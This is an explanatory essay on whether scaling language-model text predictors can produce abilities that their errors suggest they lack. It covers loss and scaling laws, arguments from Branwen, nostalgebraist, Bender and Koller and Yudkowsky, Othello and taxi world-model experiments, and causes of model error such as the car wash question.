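# Can scaling a text predictor produce abilities that its current errors suggest it lacks, and why do experts disagree?

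## What is a text predictor, and what does it mean to scale one?

A text predictor is a computer model trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. Every large language model, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts out as one. By 2026 these models had very uneven abilities. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, had reached about 90 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Yet Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5 per cent of the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), some of which only require counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent on the same puzzles.

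Some researchers expect that scaling will remove such failures, and that systems built this way will become very capable and perhaps dangerous. Others think the failures show a limit that scaling cannot overcome. They disagree partly about what "scaling" and "built this way" cover, so this section first explains how these systems are built and scaled.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Common words are single tokens, and rare ones are split into several. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of Norway is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Oslo" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens.

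To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers. Later predictions depend on the tokens already drawn, so an unlucky early draw can lead to a wrong answer. Developers can remove the randomness by having the software always take the most probable token.

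Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, built a text predictor small enough to describe completely. Its texts are solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. The vocabulary has 17 tokens: the fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop. Each text begins with sixteen tokens that record the starting board, followed by one token for each tile that moves and then the full stop. Bhatia trained a network of the same type as ChatGPT's on a million of these texts, generated by a conventional solving algorithm. Predicting the next token in a solution means choosing the next move. The model matched the algorithm's moves exactly on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. Memorization cannot explain this, because the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements. The phrase "it only predicts the next token" therefore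 describes the model's output accurately but doesn't explain what good prediction requires.

### Loss

Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. That number is the loss. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(p)

If the model gives the true token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes add the most to it. The loss on a longer text is the average over its tokens.

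Suppose two models have seen the first three words of the sentence "The capital of Norway is Oslo." The probabilities below are invented.

| True next token | Weaker model: probability | Loss | Stronger model: probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Oslo | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 2.48 | | 1.52 |

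The whole difference between the two models comes from the one token that depends on a fact. Neither model could predict "Norway" well, because the writer might have picked any country. Inverting the definition of loss gives p = e^(−loss), which converts an average loss into a probability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies this conversion to individual tokens. The weaker model's average loss of 2.48 corresponds to about 8 per cent per token, and the stronger model's 1.52 to about 22 per cent.

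A model's average loss can hide large errors on rare inputs. When Bhatia gave the puzzle model a board one move away from its solution, it immediately made wrong moves, assigning them probabilities of over 97 per cent. The right move therefore had a probability below 3 per cent, which means a loss above 3.5 if that move was the true next token. But a random shuffle almost never produces a board this close to solved, so the failure adds almost nothing to the average loss on random puzzles.

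### Parameters, data and computation

The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the incoming tokens. The parameters are random at first, and so are the predictions. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, software runs the model on a large body of text, one batch at a time. After each batch, it calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss and makes all the changes at once. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next.

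Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the computation C, counted in arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text.

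Scaling means training with more parameters, data and computation while keeping the basic method. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured what it buys. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to somewhat over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

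A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable, as with "Norway" above. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

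Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten, which takes a hundred times the computation, shrinks the two terms to 0.038 and 0.086 and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81.

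How large this improvement looks depends on how it is measured. The probability per token rises from about 14 to about 16 per cent, which sounds small for a hundredfold increase in computation. But the gap between the loss and its floor halves. And because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a typical passage of a thousand tokens becomes more than 10^50 times as probable under the larger model. The formula can't be used to tell which of these measures matters for ability, since it contains no term for mathematics or for counting loops.

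It did settle how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on far less text, using about the same computation. The formula gives Gopher the higher loss, and Chinchilla did beat it on nearly every test, scoring 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0 per cent on MMLU, a large collection of exam-like questions. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Many developers now deliberately go well past it because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. The number of parameters alone has therefore become a poor guide to how far someone has scaled a model.

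Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the same formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding the constants for publication had made the predictions even worse. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The table compares the original constants with the new ones, which are shown unrounded.

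| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla (hypothetical) | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The ranking holds under the new fit, which also agrees better with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter than the old one did. But the two fits give different floors for the loss. The 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the hypothetical model, which is slightly below the level that no model of any size could reach under the 2024 constants. So two fits to largely the same experiments give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall. The gap between their predictions grows as models get larger than those in the fit, and the hypothetical model has more than forty times the parameters of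 the largest of those. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows a similar problem on the original data, where the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the fitted models and the predicted ones widened.

So the law is good evidence that loss falls smoothly with scale over the measured range, but weaker evidence about where the fall ends. A smooth fall in loss also doesn't mean that every skill improves smoothly. Hu and colleagues describe some tasks on which models improve steadily with scale, others on which they level off, and some on which they get worse.

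### From a pretrained model to a product

A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use because it continues whatever text it gets. Given a question, it may produce a second question, an advertisement or a wrong answer, since any of these can follow a question on the web. Developers turn the model into a product through post-training, which covers all later training that shapes its behaviour. An early step usually keeps the same prediction objective but trains the model on examples of good answers to requests.

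Reinforcement learning also changes the objective. The model generates many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. The scores may come from people who compare answers, from a second model fitted to such comparisons, or from an automatic check. Automatic checks work well for mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes AI's rapid progress in mathematics partly to the fact that answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes.

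Reinforcement learning changes what the model's probabilities mean. After pretraining, a probability of 0.9 on a token estimates how often human text would continue that way. After reinforcement learning, it also reflects how much that token has helped earn a high score. The model still outputs probabilities, and software samples from them in the same way, but "predictor" now describes the model only loosely. The argument that a model can only imitate its training text, whether or not it holds for pretraining, needs a further step before it applies to a model that has practised against a checker.

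Developers can also apply more computation to a hard question without training a larger model, by having the model write out its reasoning. A standard model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do little computation on a long problem if it must answer immediately. If it writes out intermediate steps first, later predictions can use those steps, and the total computation grows with the number of tokens written.

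A model can also use tools by generating a command, for instance to run a program or search a database. The surrounding software, often called a harness, recognises the command, carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this loop until the task is finished is called an agent. The harness can greatly affect performance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a neutral harness and 99.9 per cent with a specialised proprietary one. Some results also come from many agents rather than one model continuing one text. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The work had taken about ten thousand agents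 88 hours, if the figures in Life.ru's Russian news report *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* are right.

### The narrow claim and the broad claim

Two claims about scaling are easy to confuse. The narrow claim is that pretraining alone, with enough parameters, data and computation, will lower the loss far enough for the missing abilities to appear. The broad claim is that systems built on a text predictor can gain those abilities with whatever post-training, written reasoning and tools prove useful.

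The narrow and broad claims need different evidence. The Chinchilla formula describes pretraining, so it bears directly only on the narrow claim. Reinforcement learning has no public formula as well established, although developers have put more and more computation into it and call that scaling too. A proof produced by thousands of agents supports the broad claim but is little evidence for or against the narrow one, because nobody can tell from the proof how much of the work a larger pretrained model would have done alone. If more pretraining stopped improving models, the narrow claim would be seriously weakened, but the broad claim could still hold because other sources of improvement would remain. Someone who says that scaling has stopped working and someone who says that progress has not slowed may therefore both be right.

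The broad claim needs a boundary, or it becomes true of any machine that contains a language model. A calculator, search engine or proof checker can reasonably count as a tool, since a human mathematician would use the same ones and still get the credit. But if the surrounding software contained a separate reasoning engine that found the answers, and the language model only put them into English, the system's success would be little evidence of what text predictors can do. Most real systems fall somewhere between these cases, and people who agree on every benchmark score can still disagree about which component was responsible for it.

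## Does predicting text well require understanding what it describes?

A low loss shows that a model predicts text well. Much of the argument over scaling depends on whether a model must understand what the text describes to predict it well.

### The argument from prediction

The best-known argument that predicting text well requires understanding what it describes comes from the writer Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay is about GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had just announced. Branwen argued that training removes the easiest errors first. A network learns how often each letter occurs, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. Learning each of these lowers the loss until there is little more to gain from it. The remaining errors depend on the subject of the text, for example on whether a character is still alive or what a freezer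 does to ice cream. Branwen argued that a network can only reduce those errors by representing such facts in some form.

Branwen measures loss in bits per character, using base-2 logarithms instead of the natural logarithms in the previous section. A guess between two equally likely options therefore has a loss of one bit. The losses below are his rough figures, and the probabilities are calculated from them.

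| Loss (bits per character) | Typical probability of the right character | What the network has learned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | Nothing |
| About 5 | 3% | Frequencies of letters and spaces |
| 3 to 4 | 6 to 13% | Words, punctuation, plurals |
| Just under 3 | Just over 13% | Which words belong together |
| About 2 | 25% | Enough about word order for sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | 25 to 50% | Text that sounds human for a few sentences |
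| About 0.7 | 62% | (A person guessing) |

Grave errors add very little to a model's prediction loss when it is measured in bits per character. One of Branwen's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has learned nothing about names and gives "he" and "she" equal probability loses one bit on that word. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, and most sentences contain no such choice. Even a model that put 99 per cent on "he" would lose only 6.6 bits, or 0.09 per character. Branwen puts the loss from contradictions across longer stretches, such as calling a character alive and then, ten sentences later, dead, at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

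So a fall in loss that looks trivial might make the network's text much more coherent. But for the same reason, training rewards the network far less for keeping track of who is dead than for learning a few thousand more surnames.

A network could predict text by memorizing instead of understanding, but Branwen argues that memorizing eventually takes more space. At first it takes less, because a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and ten billion ways to add two numbers below 100,000. As the training text supplies more sums, the table of memorized answers outgrows the procedure, which stays the same size.

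Branwen had long been unable to find a clear flaw in this argument, but he still found it hard to believe. It describes a predictor with very low loss without showing that a real network would ever reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might use all its capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 persuaded him because it was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and its loss still followed the earlier trend. It had also begun to learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, and he knew of nobody who had predicted at what size that would happen. His target is also uncertain. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that people predict English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. That range is wider than the gap of 0.4 bits or more that Branwen wanted scaling to close.

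### Four premises

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, split the argument into four claims:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computation and data, without any new ideas.
2. It may fall all the way to the floor set by the unpredictability of text.
3. A predictor at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities, because some texts are predictable only to someone who could write an advanced mathematics textbook or translate between any two languages.
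4. Ability grows fast enough along the way for feasible amounts of scaling to matter.

He accepted the first three claims and rejected the last. If a noticeable gain in ability takes ten times the computation, developers can buy it. If it takes 10^100 times, scaling won't produce that gain in practice, even if the first three claims are true. The abilities people care about most may also depend on the final reductions in loss just above its minimum, which are too small for any ordinary test set to measure.

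We can't answer this question from the Chinchilla formula, because it predicts only the total loss. In the previous section's example, a hundredfold increase in computation lowered the predicted loss by roughly 0.04 bits per character, assuming about four characters per token. If each serious kind of mistake adds a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss, eliminating about four hundred kinds would account for the whole reduction. But the reduction could equally come from better prediction of rare names and half-remembered passages, with all of the serious mistakes remaining.

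In 2021 the evidence for the fourth claim was mostly that GPT-3 seemed much cleverer than GPT-2. nostalgebraist pointed out that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tests they shared. Researchers had trained BERT-Large on each task, while GPT-3 had received only a prompt with examples. He thought nobody could tell whether GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompted results showed or its extra parameters had added very little.

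Another pseudonymous writer, janus, replied that small gains in accuracy multiply over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in about one attempt in 38,000. At 99 per cent accuracy it succeeds in 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent in about 90 per cent.

nostalgebraist expected larger models to produce text that sounded more and more like abstract reasoning, and expected little to come of it. The research-level mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 contradicts that forecast. But those systems are more than pretrained predictors, so their results support the fourth claim only in its broad form. nostalgebraist wrote most of the essay in July 2021, and when he published it that November, he noted that he no longer fully endorsed all of it.

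### Compressed memorization

In a comment under the same essay, nostalgebraist gave a rival account of what training produces, which he called "compressed memorization". In this account, a model first learns real rules, such as those of syntax, then uses them to pack a vast amount of training text into its parameters in a blurred form. Given a prompt, it in effect averages over the many stored texts that resemble the prompt, so superficial features cancel out and deeper ones add up. Compression doesn't require understanding the content. The file-compression program gzip, for example, can shrink a treatise on algebraic geometry. A model could therefore keep lowering its loss for a long time by storing examples of reasoning, without learning to reason.

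If this account is right, success should depend on wording, because the wording determines which stored texts the prompt resembles. janus had found an example in GPT-3, which sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28 per cent of the time when the prompt described the task in English, and 50 per cent after ten solved examples. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python, although this prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model had no general method of sorting and was averaging over programming tutorials. janus thought that it had learned to sort but often failed to use what it had learned.

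Success rates of this kind fit both readings. Success on inputs that the model cannot have stored is better evidence. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model solved boards it cannot have stored, yet it failed on boards one move from the solution, which a general method should have solved at once. A third possibility is that a model learns a method that works only where training examples are plentiful, and this possibility comes up again in the experiments below.

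### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that even unlimited text and an ideal learner would not produce understanding. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding means recovering i from e. A model trained only on form is given the expressions but not what speakers use them to communicate, so it has no way to learn how the two are connected.

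Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, which requires only plausible replies. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with a compliment that B often used. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

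A second thought experiment involves a model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but on no inputs or outputs. According to the argument, the model will fail if asked to run a program, because nothing in its training data connected programs with what they do.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view a lasting slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot stitches together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Bender still holds this view in *The AI Con*, a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, where she describes language models as machines for extruding synthetic text.

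The Java example also exposes a weakness in the argument. Real code on GitHub includes tests, which specify the output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller concede this, but reply that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. That seems wrong for a text predictor. If a file states that add(2, 3) should equal 5, the model is penalised in training if it fails to predict the 5, whether or not anyone has told it what a test is. Ordinary text has similar passages, such as worked sums, recipes that describe what went wrong, and repair manuals. Training on these passages penalises the model for mistakes about the world, even though they don't put it in contact with the world.

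*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a different reply based on predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain also learns by predicting its next input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If brains get a model of the world that way, the fact that a machine only predicts doesn't show that it lacks one. This is a weaker reply to Bender and Koller's own argument, because a brain predicts sights and sounds, while their octopus has only words. Bender and Koller also cite evidence that hearing words isn't enough for children to learn a language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by playing briefly with a Mandarin speaker but not from recordings.

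Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings, and they accept that a model could learn some aspects of meaning if its data linked text to something else. Most current products have been trained on images or on scored tasks, so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. For pure text predictors, Bender and Koller forecast that their use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who knows what the words refer to. Experiments can test this forecast but not the definition of meaning, so a person who adopts that definition can accept every result in the rest of this section and still deny that the models understand.

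### Are the writers a ceiling?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that the training task does not limit a predictor to the knowledge of the people who wrote its training text. His essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8,633, 89, 97". The predictor is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can write the line in an instant, but no known method can predict it.

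Other text is also harder to predict than to write, though by a smaller margin. The researchers who write the results section of a scientific paper report what they observed in a laboratory, but the model must predict it. An essay may have taken a week to write, but the model must predict each word in one pass. Predicting a person's mistakes is harder than making them, because the prediction must account for both the right answer and how that person goes wrong. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses this asymmetry to argue that the model's ability isn't capped at that of the smartest human writer.

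Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that a task can reward superhuman ability without any network reaching it. Performance at chess and computing the digits of pi can also exceed human level, but nobody infers that everything trained on them becomes superhuman. The post shows that text prediction still rewards improvement beyond human ability, but how far a given network improves depends on its architecture, data and training.

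Another argument is that the training data limit the model. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the actual distribution of text on the web, which contains no superhuman work. For example, the prompt "Here is a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis:" refers to a famous unsolved problem, and on the web such a line is nearly always followed by an amateur's mistake. A model that had somehow found a proof would still predict the text better by continuing with the mistake, and further training would make it better at doing so. Learning basic facts improves prediction, but where the writers are wrong, accurate prediction requires repeating their errors. The data may also fit many explanations of how they came about, and a model that can't run experiments has no way to choose among them.

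The two arguments are compatible because Yudkowsky's is about what a network may have to compute internally, while the other is about the text it produces when software samples from its probabilities. A predictor could encode more knowledge than any author has and still produce text like an average author's. Reinforcement learning is one way to change the text it produces.

Lowering the sampling temperature is a much simpler change that can also help. Sampling at temperature T raises each predicted probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one, so a low T favours the likeliest outputs. *Transcendence* (2024) reports on networks that learned chess by predicting the next move in public records of human games. One trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played above the highest rating in their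 training data, but only at low temperature.

Sampling at a low temperature works like a vote in which the most common move usually wins. In an invented example, 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60 per cent divide equally among six different blunders. Ordinary sampling reproduces these proportions, so it blunders 60 per cent of the time. At T = 0.25 the best move's share rises to about 98 per cent. The network has learned from weak players, and the vote removes their errors because the errors differ. But if most of the players make the same mistake, low-temperature sampling makes that mistake even more often. The chess result therefore refutes the claim that an imitator can never beat the people it imitates, but it does not show that a predictor can find moves that hardly any of them would consider.

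### A board inside the network

These arguments concern what a network might do to lower its loss. Researchers have studied what networks actually do by training small ones on games, where the researchers know the true state of play at every step. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves shows which squares are full but not who holds them, and a player must work out who holds them to tell which moves are legal.

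Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square open to play, and it received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test for memorization, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was illegal in 0.02 per cent of cases.

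Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represented the board internally. As it reads each move, the network produces numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute its prediction. They trained separate small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from these activations. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26.2 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Most of the information had therefore come from the network's training and could not have been computed by the probe itself.

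A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board information. They altered the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, each list of predicted moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the change. On 1,000 other boards, which can't arise in legal play, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network was using something that works as a board, and stored games do not easily explain the result because no training game could have contained those impossible boards.

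*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why simple linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had been wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. The network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Converting "mine" to "black" also depends on whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two facts. With the new labels, linear probes worked well, and adding or subtracting a suitable list of numbers was enough to change the network's representation of the board.

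Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven types of language model. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With 2 million games, error rates were still between 7.6 and 16.6 per cent. Even with the full set, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. If the second move had been as easy as the first, the rate would have stayed under 0.2 per cent. Reliably choosing a legal next move is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model tracks the board reliably.

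Yuan and Søgaard also found that they could line up one model's activations with another's, with up to 99 per cent accuracy and without using matched examples. They present this as a counter-example to Bender and Koller's octopus argument. The result is good evidence that different networks settle on the same structure. But all of the models learned from moves alone, so a defender of the octopus argument can reply that they could share a structure without any of them understanding what a disc is.

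Philosophers have drawn on the same case. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it with a story that serves as a counterpart to the octopus. A creature starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal, during someone's game of Othello. The player then discovers two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches the current board, and concludes that the creature is keeping track of the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) judges understanding by whether a system contains an internal model of its target, and uses Othello-GPT as an example of one that does. The network therefore understands something about Othello by that standard, but not by Bender and Koller's, whatever further probes find.

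### Good predictions from a bad map

Other experiments show that a network can predict text almost perfectly without a correct model of what the text describes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. Almost every turn the networks produced was legal. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks recognized when two routes led to the same junction, and whether they told different junctions apart. The networks often failed at both. The street map that best fitted their output contained streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles.

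The faulty map made little difference on ordinary trips. But when the software forced detours at about one turn in a hundred, a network trained on shortest routes completed only about two-thirds of its trips, down from nearly all. Networks trained on random routes did better. By the same checks, a network trained on random Othello games had recovered the structure of the game, but one trained on championship games had not.

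One explanation is that random play reaches strange positions, and a network needs the real rules to continue from them. Skilled players and taxi drivers keep to a small part of what is possible, where shortcuts work. If so, models of human text may also learn shortcuts, since people don't write random legal sentences. The amount of data may matter too, because there were only about 140,000 championship games against 20 million random ones. In Yuan and Søgaard's results, models trained on the full championship set chose illegal moves 3.3 to 13.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on 200,000 random games did so 13.6 to 45 per cent of the time, with each group tested on games of its own kind. So human games are easier to continue legally, although the checks by Vafa and colleagues suggest that a network learns less of the underlying rules from them.

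For the 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits of planets around stars. It predicted later positions almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravitation generates all such orbits from one formula, so a network that had found the law should have been able to use it for related tasks. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. That formula was nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb for extending orbits. The experiment shows that excellent prediction had not made the law easy to use, though some trace of the law might have been present that the further training failed to draw on.

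Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan identified a way the training method itself can hide the important step. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), the network receives a shuffled list of links that form a star, with several straight arms leading out from a centre. It must write the path from the centre to the end of one named arm. Only the first step is hard, because it requires tracing the arm back from its end. After that, each point has a single link onwards, which the network can look up.

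During training, a text predictor always sees the correct path so far. It quickly learns to look up the next link, which is enough for every step but the first. Almost nothing is then left in the data to teach it to trace an arm backwards. On new stars it guessed the first step, so with five arms it was right about one time in five. Its loss was close to zero on every token except the one that needed planning. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the network write the path in reverse, starting from the named end, it learned the task easily. The failure therefore came from the training method combined with the order in which the path was written, and it doesn't prove that such a network could not represent the answer.

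### From small models to large ones

Small models make good test cases because researchers can control and check so much about them. With Othello, for example, they can list the true state of the board, keep chosen games out of the training data and alter single squares. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something is impossible. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that next-token training can produce only surface statistics, while the taxi and orbit networks show that a model can predict almost perfectly without having found the true structure.

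A few small cases can't show how often large models learn an accurate internal model of what text describes, or how often they rely on shortcuts. Othello-GPT had a world of 64 squares, 20 million games and no false statements in its data. Web text describes a vastly larger world, thinly and with many errors, and most of what it describes never appears in full. This makes a complete and accurate internal model less likely. But a large model meets the same fact in many settings, which the taxi networks did not. A shortcut that works in one setting may fail in the next, and training then favours learning what the settings share. Post-training favours this further, because a model that practises against a checker ends up in positions its training text never covered.

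Li and colleagues left open whether their result would carry over to models of natural language, and suggested starting with models whose training text includes some records of games. Probing is hard to apply beyond such cases because it requires a list of right answers, and for most passages on the web nobody can fully specify the situation the text describes. Researchers can still check one subject at a time, and they may find that the same model represents one subject accurately but relies on shortcuts for another.

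## What does an error show about what a model can do?

A model that represents some subjects accurately and relies on shortcuts in others will make mistakes that are hard to interpret. People who cite such mistakes often infer both that the model lacks an ability and that its larger successors will lack it too.

The claim that a model lacks an ability and the claim that its successors will lack it need different evidence. A model can have an ability and fail to use it on a given occasion, so an error supports the claim about this model only if other explanations are unlikely. The claim about successors needs results from models of different sizes, or a reason why the cause of the error would persist with more parameters, data and computation, and a longer list of one model's errors provides neither.

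### Causes of error

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they say. Someone who knows English grammar can still garble a sentence when tired. The same distinction applies to language models, whose errors have at least six kinds of cause.

| Cause | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The model has no working method for a type of puzzle | Change the wording, add examples and tools, train further, and see whether the failure remains |
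| Misread request | A pretrained model answers a question with another question | State the task more fully |
| Splitting of text into tokens | A model that reads "strawberry" as one to three tokens miscounts its r's | Put spaces between the letters |
| Output limit | The full solution is longer than the text the model may write | Raise the limit, or ask for a program that prints the solution |
| Random sampling | The software draws an unlikely wrong token | Repeat the question, or always take the most probable token |
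| Imitation of fallible writers | The model repeats a popular myth because web text does | Ask for the answer a specialist would give |

Scaling affects these causes differently. A larger model can memorize more spellings, but it still doesn't receive the letters separately. A better predictor of web text may repeat popular myths more faithfully. Errors like these can persist through several generations of models that all have the ability. If the ability is missing, further training may supply it, possibly as soon as the next generation.

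The distinction between competence and performance can also be abused. If a model's defenders blame every failure on performance, no result can count against its competence. A testable claim about capability has to name the conditions under which the model is expected to succeed, including the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 an easy question spread across social media. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

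Opper, a company that sells access to many models, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Cnews.cz's *„Mám jet do myčky autem, nebo jít pěšky?“* reports that 42 of the 53 chose walking. Opper then asked each model ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, were right every time, and 33 were wrong every time. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 per cent said "drive".

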